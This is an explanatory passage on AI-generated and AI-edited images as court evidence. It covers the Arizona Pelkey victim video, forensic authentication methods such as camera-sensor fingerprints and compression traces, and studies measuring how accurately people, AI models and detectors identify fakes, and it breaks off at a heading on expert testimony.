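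The court compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs were emotional and close to the limit of what was fair, but they recorded a real event.

The prosecution had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and the script matched a statement he had once written. That is a good reason to let Wales describe what he was like, but the words in the script are still hers. Wales told Gault that she was prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, which would let the judge hear the same message while always knowing that she was the one speaking.

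The finding that the video made the hearing unfair is harder to assess. A forgiving message seems more likely to shorten a sentence than to lengthen it. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the panel acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Seeing a likeable, forgiving man may have made his death seem a greater loss. Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, but that he mentioned the video only once in about half an hour of speaking. Bot Mutiny counters that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times.

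In NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), Maura Grossman, the professor who co-designed the balancing test for deepfakes, saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video. She thought its impact was limited because a judge, not a jury, watched it and nobody had submitted it as evidence "per se". Judge Lang's response is a reason to doubt that a judge's training gives enough protection, because he knew that AI had made the video and still spoke of the forgiveness as Pelkey's own.

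### Proof and illustration

*People v. Bowley* distinguishes pictures that are evidence in themselves from pictures that only help explain testimony, and this distinction also applies to AI images. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, lets a judge allow an illustrative aid, such as a surveyor's sketch of a room, unless dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors normally cannot take it into their deliberations.

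Suppose the tenant had lost the ceiling photograph and asked an AI tool to draw the bedroom with a metre-wide stain. If clearly labelled, the image could illustrate the tenant's testimony but would not support it, because the landlord could generate an equally realistic picture of a hand-sized stain. A plain sketch with the width marked would explain either account just as well, with less risk that jurors would remember it as a photograph.

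Upscaled recordings are harder to classify. Resch expects prosecutors to present them as duplicates of the original or as visual aids. Under the federal definition, a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original, and Resch argues that a version with generated detail does not. A visual aid must fairly represent what it is presented as showing.

Whether an AI-enhanced photograph is proof or only an aid depends less on its label than on how a party uses it. If a prosecutor points to a crisp O in an AI-upscaled image of a licence plate and asks jurors to conclude that the defendant's car was there, the image is proof, even if everyone has called it an aid. If the prosecutor needs only the car's colour, which is visible in the original, the AI version is unnecessary.

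### Keeping a record of the processing

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which includes US law-enforcement agencies that examine video, publishes guidance on forensic image processing. According to Resch, the group favours documented, repeatable methods and warns that machine-learning processing can be hard to identify and replicate. Good practice starts with leaving the native file untouched and working on a copy. If a later step introduces an error, as in Westbrook, someone can find it by comparing the processed copy with the native file.

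The examiner should log each step in order, with the program, its version and the settings. Resch also advises defence lawyers to ask whether the examiner tried several settings and why they chose one result over the others. An examiner who runs an AI tool ten times on a blurred plate may get an O, a U and an X for the same character, and could show the court only the one that matches the suspect's car.

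The court should see the original and the processed version side by side, enlarged to the same size. The label should state what AI changed. "Enhanced" could mean brightened or largely generated, whereas from "AI produced the letters in this image; the original is unreadable" jurors can learn what they cannot rely on. Even a clear label may not be enough. The Arizona court held that disclosure did not cure the Pelkey video, because the problem was whose words the likeness was speaking.

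Investigators should keep the same records even when they don't plan to show the picture in court. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police increasingly use AI tools to generate leads and might not disclose the processing to the defence. If an AI tool turned the unclear character on the grey plate into an O, officers might search only for cars with an O and never check the one with a U. Defence lawyers cannot know that the original picture fitted other cars equally well unless they receive the log.

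## Forensic examination of an image file

A forensic examiner examines an image file, and if possible the device that made it, and gives the court an opinion on whether anyone altered the picture. This work relies on the idea that capturing a picture leaves distinctive marks in the data, and so does every later processing step (Caldelli, Amerini and colleagues, 2010, *Multimedia Forensic Techniques for Acquisition Device Identification and Digital Image Authentication*). Examiners looked for such marks long before digital cameras. According to SWGDE's guidelines on image analysis, Marcus Root examined a clergyman's supposed colour photographs under a microscope in 1851 and found that someone had coloured them by hand.

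SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) tells examiners to study both the file's structure and the content of the scene. Examiners start from two competing propositions, that the picture is authentic and that it is not. A second trained person then reviews the result. To limit bias, a case manager should withhold information the examiner doesn't need, such as the landlord's opinion of the tenant in a rental dispute.

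No standard prescribes which tests an examiner must run. OSAC, the committees through which the US standards agency NIST develops forensic standards, caution that their draft guide is not a step-by-step procedure. ENFSI, the network of European forensic institutes, publishes best-practice manuals, and Krätzer (2025) combined several of them with a German code of practice to model the stages of a media examination. Two competent examiners may still choose different tests, so a lawyer can fairly ask why an examiner left one out.

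### File structure and compression

Examiners usually begin with the file's metadata and internal layout because these are quick to check. The metadata may include a thumbnail, a miniature copy of the picture, and a careless edit can leave the old thumbnail in place. A tag naming an editing program shows that the file passed through that program but not what the program changed. Missing metadata proves little, and anyone with free software can rewrite existing metadata.

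An examiner can tell whether unusual metadata suggests an edit only by comparing it with metadata from other pictures taken on the same kind of phone. Older iPhones, for example, recorded a creation time when the picture was taken and a modification time when it was saved a few seconds later. An examiner used to other brands, which recorded the same time for both, might mistake the gap for a sign of editing.

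Even one phone model produces many kinds of file. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) sorted photographs by resolution and by the metadata fields they contained. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max, they found 48 combinations common enough to study, and each of 42 came from only one user. The examiner therefore needs reference pictures from the same model, software version and camera mode, ideally from the phone itself. If the phone's software has been updated since the ceiling photograph was taken, new pictures may differ from it for that reason alone.

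JPEG compression also leaves marks. It divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, each recording the strength of one pattern of light and dark. To save space, the software divides each number by a step size and rounds the result, then stores the step sizes in a table in the file. Phones and editing programs often use different tables, so an unfamiliar table in a supposedly native file suggests that another program saved the file.

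Saving a JPEG twice can leave gaps in the values it stores. Suppose the phone used a step size of 7 for one pattern. When a program opens the picture, the value for that pattern can only be about 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and so on. If the program then saves with a step size of 3, it divides those values by 3, rounds them and stores 0, 2, 5, 7 and 9. The numbers 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 hardly ever occur, although a single compression would have produced many of them. If the same gaps appear across thousands of blocks, the picture has almost certainly been compressed twice.

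Double compression is weak evidence of forgery because rotating a picture or sending it through an app can cause it. A different compression history in one part of the picture is stronger evidence. In a worked example from SWGDE, a laboratory finds 8×8 compression blocks in one part of an image and none elsewhere. The light, scale and depth of field in that part also differ from the surroundings, and the analyst concludes that someone manipulated the image. Strong compression afterwards can hide such a difference, and an AI tool that redraws the whole frame doesn't create one because every part of the new picture has the same history.

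### The camera fingerprint

Tiny manufacturing flaws make some pixels on a camera's sensor slightly too sensitive to light and others not sensitive enough. The resulting pattern is invisible, stays the same for years and differs from sensor to sensor. Its technical name is photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, but examiners often call it the camera fingerprint. In *Multimedia Forensics* (Sencar, Verdoliva and Memon, 2022), the image-forensics researcher Matthias Kirchner explains the method from this model of a photograph:

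I = I₀ + I₀·K + Θ

Here I is the recorded picture, I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the fingerprint and Θ is all other noise. Each symbol stands for a grid of pixels, and the multiplication works pixel by pixel. If K is 0.01 at one pixel, that pixel reads 1% too bright in every photograph. Completely dark pixels carry no fingerprint because there is no light to multiply, and overexposed pixels carry none because they are already at their maximum.

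To estimate K, the examiner collects pictures known to come from the camera. Software removes the noise from each picture I and subtracts the cleaned version from the original, which leaves a residual W made up mostly of noise. The estimate for each pixel, added up over all the pictures, is:

K̂ = Σ(W × I) / Σ(I²)

Suppose one pixel has brightness 100, 150 and 200 in three pictures, with residuals of 2, 1 and 3. The top of the fraction is 200 + 150 + 600 = 950 and the bottom is 10,000 + 22,500 + 40,000 = 72,500, so K̂ is about 0.013. Brighter pictures count for more because the fingerprint is stronger in them. Three pictures are far too few, but as the examiner adds more, the random noise averages out and the fingerprint remains.

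*Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 100 to 200 photographs as the typical number for estimating a camera's noise pattern. Kirchner considers a handful enough if they show an evenly lit surface, because they contain little scenery that could be confused with noise. An examiner holding the tenant's phone could photograph a blank wall.

The examiner then extracts the residual from the disputed picture and measures how closely it correlates with the pattern that K̂ predicts. The usual score is the squared correlation at the correct alignment divided by the average squared correlation at other alignments, where any match is accidental. If the correlation is 0.02 at the correct alignment and typically 0.001 elsewhere, the score is (0.02 / 0.001)² = 400. Examiners commonly treat a score above 60 as a match. In a 2009 test on more than a million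 pictures, this threshold matched 97.6% of pictures to the camera that took them and wrongly matched about 24 in every million pictures from other cameras.

### Looking for a region without the fingerprint

The landlord and tenant agree about which phone took the picture, so the examiner should check whether the area showing the stain carries that phone's sensor fingerprint. When someone replaces part of a photograph, the new pixels normally lack the fingerprint expected at that spot. This includes pixels copied from elsewhere in the same photograph, because they carry the pattern of a different part of the sensor.

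The examiner slides a small window across the picture and computes the correlation at each position. Kirchner reports that researchers often use windows of 64×64 pixels, since smaller ones contain too little signal and larger ones miss small changes. If the ceiling photograph is 4,032 pixels wide and covers three metres of ceiling, such a window spans about 5 cm, which is small enough to outline a metre-wide false stain.

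Dark and heavily textured areas have weak correlations even in genuine photographs, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that a region was replaced. Good software predicts how strong the correlation should be at each spot before it reports that the measured value is too low. The test works well on a plain white ceiling but poorly in the dim evening light.

The result also depends on whether the AI tool redraws the whole frame. Many tools do, converting the picture into a compact code and rebuilding every pixel from it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, argue mathematically that this rebuilding weakens sensor noise, because the code keeps the scene's content but drops fine random detail. The fingerprint would then fade across the entire photograph, and the examiner would find no stain-shaped gap. A masked edit can leave the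 fingerprint intact around the stain, so the examiner can compare the stain with its surroundings.

Fading across the whole picture is harder to interpret because other kinds of processing can cause it. SWGDE cautions that a camera may have taken a picture even if an examination fails to link the two. The finding is stronger if new photographs from the tenant's phone, taken in the same mode and light, clearly match the fingerprint and the ceiling photograph does not.

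### What phones and messaging apps do to the fingerprint

The strong results from 2009 came from older cameras. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) tested about 33,000 Flickr pictures and found high false alarm rates on recent devices. Modern phones process pictures so heavily that phones of the same model add a common pattern, which the test can mistake for an individual phone's fingerprint.

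Loison and colleagues tried to solve this problem using 30 recent Apple, Google and Samsung phones. They first set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone would count as matches, which they consider far too lenient for casework. Even so, for the iPhone 17 Pro Max with one version of its software, only 11% of the pictures the phone had taken were matched to it using the standard score. The researchers then subtracted each picture's average score against other phones of the same model and software version. This removed much of the common pattern and raised the figure to 94%. The improvement was smaller elsewhere, and for one group of Samsung phones only 44% of pictures were matched using the corrected score.

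These results suggest that the fingerprint survives modern processing, but Loison and colleagues say the corrected score is not ready for real cases. They had at most six phones of any one model and software version, and the score assumes that one of the phones tested took the picture. That assumption would be unfair to a defendant whose phone was the closest match but did not take the picture.

Two ordinary camera features matter more for the ceiling photograph because their effects can look like an edit. In high dynamic range (HDR) mode, a phone merges several exposures and shifts parts of them by a few pixels to align them. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports different shifts in different parts of one HDR picture. An examiner who doesn't correct for these shifts may find the fingerprint missing from a region that nobody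 touched. Portrait mode blurs the background artificially, and the blurred areas in the Samsung pictures no longer matched the pattern at all.

Phone camera processing often leaves a record in the file. Samsung phones, for example, write labels into a private part of the file when they merge exposures. An examiner who has the phone can also take raw pictures, which skip most of the processing. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues used raw pictures from a Galaxy S10 to estimate the phone's fingerprint, and recognised 94% of its ordinary pictures with no false matches. Samsung's cheaper A5 series phones do not offer raw capture.

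The choice of reference pictures matters too. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) reports that when the same photographs were processed with different software, the correlation between the resulting fingerprints fell by 62% on average. If the tenant used a third-party camera app, the examiner should take the reference pictures with the same app.

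Messaging apps shrink and recompress pictures, which weakens the fingerprint but doesn't always destroy it. It survived compression by all 13 social networks examined in *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020). A small test by Fontani (2019), published by the forensic software company Amped, used pictures that had passed through Facebook. The company's software matched 50 of 50 from an iPhone 6 Plus and 47 of 50 from a Sony phone, but only 9 of 50 from a Huawei. These tests all checked whether a whole picture matched a phone. Finding a gap in a small window is harder because the window contains much less signal. The landlord's copy of the ceiling photograph might therefore match the tenant's phone and still be useless for testing the stain.

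### Shadows, reflections and perspective

The examiner can also check whether the shadows and perspective in the scene are geometrically consistent. This needs only the visible picture, so it can work on a screenshot or a print. If one small lamp lights a room, straight lines drawn on the photograph from points on the shadows through the parts of the objects that cast them should all meet at the lamp. Edges that are parallel in the room, such as the two long sides of a ceiling, run towards a single vanishing point in the picture.

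Flat mirrors follow the same rule. Lines from objects to their reflections are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they are parallel in the room and should meet at one point in the photograph. Suppose the ceiling photograph includes a mirrored wardrobe door, and the examiner marks three details and their reflections. Positions are in pixels from the left and top edges.

| Detail | Position in the room | Position in the mirror |
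|---|---|---|
| Base of the light fitting | 700, 320 | 900, 640 |
| End of the curtain rail | 1800, 200 | 1200, 650 |
| Right-hand tip of the stain | 1240, 440 | 1060, 620 |

The lines joining the light fitting and the curtain rail to their reflections meet at (1000, 800). The stain's line moves 180 pixels left as it drops 180 pixels from the ceiling to the mirror. Another 180 pixels down, it reaches (880, 800), 120 pixels from the meeting point. If the examiner marked the stain's two positions to within 5 pixels in each direction, the error there would be at most about 30 pixels. That is too small to explain the gap, but an AI edit that widened the stain on the ceiling without changing its reflection could explain it.

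The examiner would still have to rule out innocent causes of a failed test. A phone lens can bend straight lines, a cheap mirror may not be flat, and it is easy to match the wrong two points on a ragged stain. A good AI tool might also redraw the reflection in the right place, so passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it.

Without a mirror, geometry is little use in the ceiling case, because a stain has no straight edges and casts no shadow. The examiner could use the light fitting as a scale to estimate the stain's apparent width, but that only measures what the picture shows. SWGDE's advice on computer-generated images concentrates on people, including their hair, skin creases and fingers, so it doesn't help with a ceiling.

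### Traces left by image generators

Image generators leave faint statistical patterns. Nebioglu and colleagues put genuine photographs through the encoding and rebuilding step of an AI editor without changing anything in the scene, and one detector classified 91% of the results as fake. When they restored the original pixels around real AI edits, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%, close to guessing, because the detectors had mostly been responding to the rebuilt background.

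Newer editors that follow written instructions pose a similar problem. *Seeing the Edit* (November 2026) used 253,000 edited pictures and 171,000 authentic ones. On edits to part of a picture, no existing detector scored above 58 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Specialised forensic detectors scored between 98.7 and 100 after training on pictures from a particular editor. But they still flagged that editor's output when the researchers had undone the edit, and they failed on pictures from other editors.

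A trained detector might therefore show that a particular AI editor had processed the ceiling photograph, but not that it had enlarged the stain. An honest tenant who used the same tool to straighten the picture could leave the same trace. To prove the landlord's claim, the examiner would need to find the changed region, and current methods are poor at that. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) tested these methods on 231,000 pictures from four instruction-based editors. The methods' performance dropped sharply, and those trained on one editor adapted poorly to the others.

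Nobody can say in advance how long these traces will remain usable. A trace stays in a stored file as long as nobody processes the file again, but an examiner can recognise it only with samples from the editor that made it. OpenAI released new image models in September and November 2026, and any new release may leave a different trace. If a company withdraws an old model, nobody can make new samples from it, so an examiner who expects a long lawsuit should collect samples early.

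### The ceiling photograph with the phone and without it

The examiner's prospects in the ceiling case depend mostly on what the parties hand over.

| Test | Native file and phone | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata and file structure | The examiner can compare them with other pictures from the phone | They describe the screenshot, not the photograph |
| Compression | May reveal that another program saved the file | Resizing has removed most traces |
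| Camera fingerprint | May outline a replaced area | Probably too weak to test the stain |
| Geometry | Possible if the scene has suitable details | Possible, but less precise |
| Generator traces | Useful if the examiner has samples from the right editor | Weaker after resizing |

If the examiner had the phone, they would copy its contents and use it to photograph a blank wall to estimate the camera's fingerprint. They would also take a few pictures of the repainted ceiling in the evening, in the same camera mode, to see how strong the fingerprint should be in that light.

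An AI edit would be unlikely if the file matched the camera app's other files in every respect and the fingerprint continued unbroken across the stain, which would be the best result for the tenant. The landlord's case would be strongest if the fingerprint were clear on the surrounding ceiling but missing across most of the stain, and the test pictures showed no such gap, because the phone's own processing could hardly explain that.

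The result could be less clear if the flatmate used a tool that redraws the whole frame and then saved over the original. The file's structure would probably look wrong, and the fingerprint would be faint everywhere. The examiner could report that the file had not come straight from the camera app, but might not be able to say what had changed or who had changed it. An older copy in a backup or in the landlord's messages might show what had changed better than any test of the edited file.

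A screenshot contains only what the screen displayed. If the phone shows the 4,032-pixel-wide photograph at a width of 1,200 pixels, each pixel in the screenshot averages about eleven from the photograph, which removes most of the fingerprint. A 64-pixel window also covers 16 cm of ceiling instead of 5 cm. The examiner would have to try many sizes and positions to line up what is left of the fingerprint, and each attempt adds a chance of an accidental match.

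An honest examiner given only the screenshot would probably report that the tests can't settle the question. That result should not count against the tenant, because people take screenshots for innocent reasons, but it gives the landlord's lawyer a good reason to ask for the phone before the tenant trades it in.

### Why "no sign of editing" does not mean "genuine"

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence acknowledges that someone can alter a single image so well that a trained examiner misses the change. It therefore recommends examining a series of pictures of the same subject. Three photographs of a ceiling, taken from different corners of the room, would be much harder to fake than one.

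Under the guidance, an examiner who finds alterations may conclude that a picture is not authentic. One who finds none after a thorough examination may say that manipulation is unlikely, but cannot prove that it never happened. The weight a court should give this second finding depends on whether the tests could have detected the suspected edit. Testing the native file and the phone gives an examiner some basis for calling manipulation unlikely. The same finding from a screenshot would mean almost nothing, because the tests would probably have found no sign of editing whether or not the picture had been edited.

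SWGDE suggests that examiners also consider whether anyone had the access, skill, time and software to make the suspected change. Examiners could once use these criteria to dismiss suspicions about many ordinary photographs. Now that AI editing is so easy, only access is still likely to be a useful criterion.

A picture can also pass every test and still mislead. The tenant could have made the stain larger with cold tea before taking the photograph. The file would be native, the fingerprint intact and the shadows correct, because the camera did record a metre-wide stain. SWGDE calls this staging and notes that detecting it may require comparing the picture with the real scene, but in this case the landlord has painted over the stain.

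## How accurately people and software detect AI images

A forensic examination takes a specialist's time and works best with access to the phone. Most people who receive a disputed photograph have only a copy, which they look at closely, ask an AI model about or run through a detector. A June 2026 study by Tan and colleagues comes closest to testing these methods on the kinds of photographs that small disputes involve. Its image set is called SLED-1400 (Synthetic Legal Evidence Detection).

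### The SLED-1400 study

The researchers collected 200 genuine photographs, twenty in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts, and left out staged or studio-quality pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each photograph. Six image generators each made one picture from every description, for a total of 1,200 fakes. The researchers used whatever the generators produced, whereas a forger would make several pictures and submit the best.

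The participants were 136 adults recruited online, with no forensic training required. Each judged ten genuine and ten fake images, knowing that some might be AI-made, and could not zoom in. Four AI models that can interpret pictures (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 images.

Two numbers describe how accurately a person or program detects fakes. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine photographs that are wrongly flagged. Both are needed, because a program that flags every image catches every fake but also flags every genuine photograph.

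| Images | Flagged as fake by people | Flagged as fake by the four AI models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| All fakes | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

In Tan and colleagues' study, people flagged 35.8% of the genuine photographs and 48.5% of the fakes from the two hardest generators. If they had been guessing, they would have flagged 35.8% of those fakes too, so the difference suggests a weak ability to tell them apart, though far too weak to decide a case. Tan and colleagues describe the results on these generators as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%, which slightly understates that ability.

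People rejected genuine receipts more often than any other genuine exhibits. They rejected 51.3% of them, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on thermal paper. With damaged electronics, they accepted 43.1% of the fakes. For household damage, probably the category closest to the ceiling photograph, they rejected 28.6% of the real photographs and accepted 37.2% of the fakes, but those figures come from only 71 judgements.

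Slower answers were less accurate, probably because they concerned harder pictures. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. People had some sense of their own limits, since those who felt completely certain were right 82% of the time.

The AI models' confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7 out of 7. These figures are low partly because six of every seven images in the set were fake, so a model that usually answers "real" is usually wrong. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted. On that measure, GPT-5.1 scored 66.1%, people 64.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 78.9%.

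The models' answers alone understated how well they could tell fakes from genuine photographs. When Tan and colleagues combined each answer with its stated confidence to rank the images, Gemini 3 Flash placed a fake above a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Lowering the threshold for calling an image fake would therefore catch more fakes but also flag some genuine photographs.

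Asking several AI models whether an image is fake helps less than it seems, because their errors overlap. The four models tested all missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. People's errors overlapped less. One participant judged a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes to be fake, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models judged it real because the texture and lighting looked natural. Still, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15.2% of the images.

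The study tested wholly generated images, but the landlord alleges an edit to a real photograph. The participants also lacked the messages, testimony and other exhibits that a court would have. Training might improve people's results. Pal (2026) reports in *What happens when AI detectors fail?* that researchers found structured practice made people much better at spotting AI faces. But a stained ceiling has none of the features that such training teaches people to check.

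### Fakes that have circulated in public

Older detectors did very badly on SLED-1400. One, from the 2020 paper "CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now", caught 1.2% of the fakes. Another, from 2023, caught none. Both were trained on images from generators that people no longer use much, so their failure is weak evidence of how well current detectors work.

Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test in October 2026. They searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for images that had circulated in public, and human reviewers checked the evidence that AI had made or edited each one. They then tested 24 systems of three kinds on the resulting 600 AI images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

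| Kind of system | Number tested | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors that analyse only the image | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| AI models specialised in forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose AI models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% |

Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 79.2%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.9% on SLED-1400, but the two sets of images differ too much for a direct comparison.

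Part of the general-purpose models' success came from knowledge of the news. One model classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Captions and visible watermarks also helped. When the researchers cropped away the surrounding social media post from 126 of the fakes, the general-purpose models' average true positive rate fell by 12.8 percentage points. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. The ceiling photograph has no caption or watermark and doesn't show a news event, so a model would have to rely on the picture itself.

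### Edits to part of a photograph

Partial edits are even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images and counted a system as successful only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. The best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, did this for eight pairs. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions. No system could distinguish the original from the edit in the pair where the edit hid a fire hazard.

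*DailyBench* (2026), a test that includes pictures in which AI has removed or replaced an object, attributes the difficulty of detecting these edits to how little of the picture is synthetic. Such edits also tend to leave fewer traces across the whole frame than full generation does.

Larger edits are easier to catch. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained only on wholly generated images. Those trained on images from many generators reliably caught medium and large edits, and edits in which the software had regenerated the picture. A metre-wide stain would fill about 12% of a picture showing three metres of ceiling, so such a detector might catch a fake one. But it might be responding to traces that the software left across the whole frame, as Nebioglu and colleagues found, in which case it would also flag a picture that had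 been through the software but whose stain was real.

Such a flag can mislead people about what AI did to a picture. In November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a picture of himself watching football with his father. Novak (2026), in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna*, reports that users ran it through Google's and OpenAI's checking sites, which flagged it, and that a note on the post called it AI-generated. The photograph was real, but Khanna had used AI to blur some family photos in it for privacy. The sites had correctly detected AI processing, but the users wrongly concluded that AI had invented the scene. If the tenant had used AI to blur a family portrait on the bedroom wall, the landlord could wrongly conclude that AI had invented the stain.

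### Compressed copies and recent phones

Detectors often lose accuracy on images that have been sent through an app or captured from a screen. RRDataset, a 2025 collection, contains images that its makers sent through online platforms, captured from a screen or photographed again. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on it, on an older laboratory set called Synthbuster and on their own collection. The table gives the true positive rates for four of the stronger detectors.

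| Detector | Laboratory images (Synthbuster) | Transmitted and recaptured copies (RRDataset) | Circulating fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 94.2% | 47.9% | 36.3% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 47.0% | 37.7% |
| OmniAID | 83.4% | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| PE-518 | 99.7% | 82.3% | 22.8% |

The collections contain different images, so copying alone may not explain the whole drop between the first two columns. PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained themselves, performed fairly well on copies but had the lowest rate of the four on circulating fakes. Changing its threshold would hardly help, because on their collection it ranked a fake above a genuine photograph only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

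Detectors can also wrongly flag genuine photographs, particularly when they have been trained on unsuitable examples. *SSAFE* (2026) compared detectors trained on different sets of images, using genuine pictures from recent smartphones and stock-photo sites and fakes from 28 recent generators. After training on one set of 50,000 images, the detector caught every picture from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which a seller could truthfully advertise, but it also wrongly flagged 70% of the genuine photographs. After training on a carefully chosen set of 10,000, it caught 94% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures and wrongly flagged under 2% of the genuine ones.

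### From a laboratory score to a court exhibit

In a hypothetical test, a company runs its detector on 500 fakes and 500 genuine photographs. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs, so the company advertises 95% accuracy. Of the 500 pictures the detector flags, 475 are fake.

The landlord runs the ceiling photograph through this detector. Any AI edit would have come from a tool released after the company trained the detector, and a messaging app has compressed the landlord's copy. Suppose the true positive rate for such fakes drops to 40%, similar to the results for circulating fakes, while the false positive rate stays at 5%. A result of "No AI detected" would then give the tenant almost no support, because the detector would miss six in ten of these fakes.

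How much the landlord can trust a flag depends on how common fakes are. If half of 1,000 such pictures were fake, the detector would flag 200 fakes and 25 genuine photographs, so 89% of its flags would be right. If only 20 of the 1,000 were fake, it would flag 8 fakes and 49 genuine photographs, so only 14% of its flags would be right. It would still classify 94% of all the pictures correctly because nearly all of them are genuine, but a program that labeled every picture genuine would classify 98% correctly.

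Nobody knows what proportion of photographs in rent disputes are fake. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the forensics researcher Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Popular posts are a poor guide to tenants' photographs, though, and challenged photographs probably include a higher proportion of fakes than unchallenged ones.

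### A free tool for Canadian courts

Maura Grossman, who helped design the balancing test for deepfakes, co-directs a Canadian project to build a free, open-source detection tool for courts. Its advisory board includes judges and organisations that support people without lawyers. According to The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026), the system combines several leading algorithms, which vote on whether AI generated an item. By late October 2026, about halfway through the two-year project, Grossman had tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much for the result to be useful.

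If five detection algorithms made independent errors and were each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 99% of the time, and only about 8% of votes would split three to two. If each were right only 60% of the time, which is close to the average balanced accuracy of the image-only detectors on circulating images, the majority would be right only 68% of the time, and 58% of votes would split three to two. Real algorithms often make the same errors, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

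One difficulty, Grossman told The Canadian Press, is that a file changes each time people post or forward it, and the original may be gone by the time someone sues three years later. These changes can weaken some traces more than others, making algorithms that rely on different traces more likely to produce conflicting results.

A split vote is disappointing, but it is less misleading than a confident score from one detector because it shows a judge that software cannot settle the question and that other evidence will have to. Grossman never expected the tool to work alone and says somebody would still have to testify to the reasons for a conclusion. The team remains hopeful but is less confident that one tool will be the answer. It plans to consult police and policymakers next.

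### Whether detection can last

OpenAI's Shira Anderson expects that there will be no scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and in principle she could be right. A detector needs some measurable difference between fakes and camera pictures. If a generator reproduced every statistical property of real photographs, including sensor noise, software that examined only the image could do no better than guess. Compression makes fakes harder to distinguish from real photographs because it removes fine detail from both.

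Researchers keep finding differences between real photographs and the output of current generators that detectors can use. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy on Chameleon, a collection of realistic AI images, more than 20 percentage points above ten earlier methods. Nebioglu and colleagues made detectors more robust by training them to locate the edited area, but detecting edits remained an open problem when the original pixels had been restored around them.

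The Chameleon result is weaker support for courtroom detection than it appears. PE-518 scored 91% (balanced accuracy) on the same collection but only 61% on fakes that had circulated in public. The social media company also had an easier task. It combined results from many posts to find accounts that published excessive amounts of AI content, so a few errors on single images mattered less than they would to a court judging one ceiling photograph.

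This difference explains much of the disagreement. Detectors will probably keep catching many fakes on large platforms for some time, because developers can retrain them on new generators' output and tolerate some mistakes. If Anderson's prediction means that all detection will fail, the evidence doesn't go that far, but it already supports her scepticism about small edits in compressed copies. A court could reasonably rely on a detector's score alone only if the detector kept its error rates low on phone pictures that had been edited with tools released after its training and then sent through ordinary messaging apps.

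## Expert testimony and the weight of a forensic finding

A laboratory finding or a detector's score usually reaches a US jury through an expert witness, and the judge must first find the expert's method reliable. Jurors and judges need the expert's help because they can't check the conclusion by looking at the picture themselves. In a study summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three Florida State researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did no better than chance on images, legal training gave no advantage, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

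### Rule 702, Daubert and Frye

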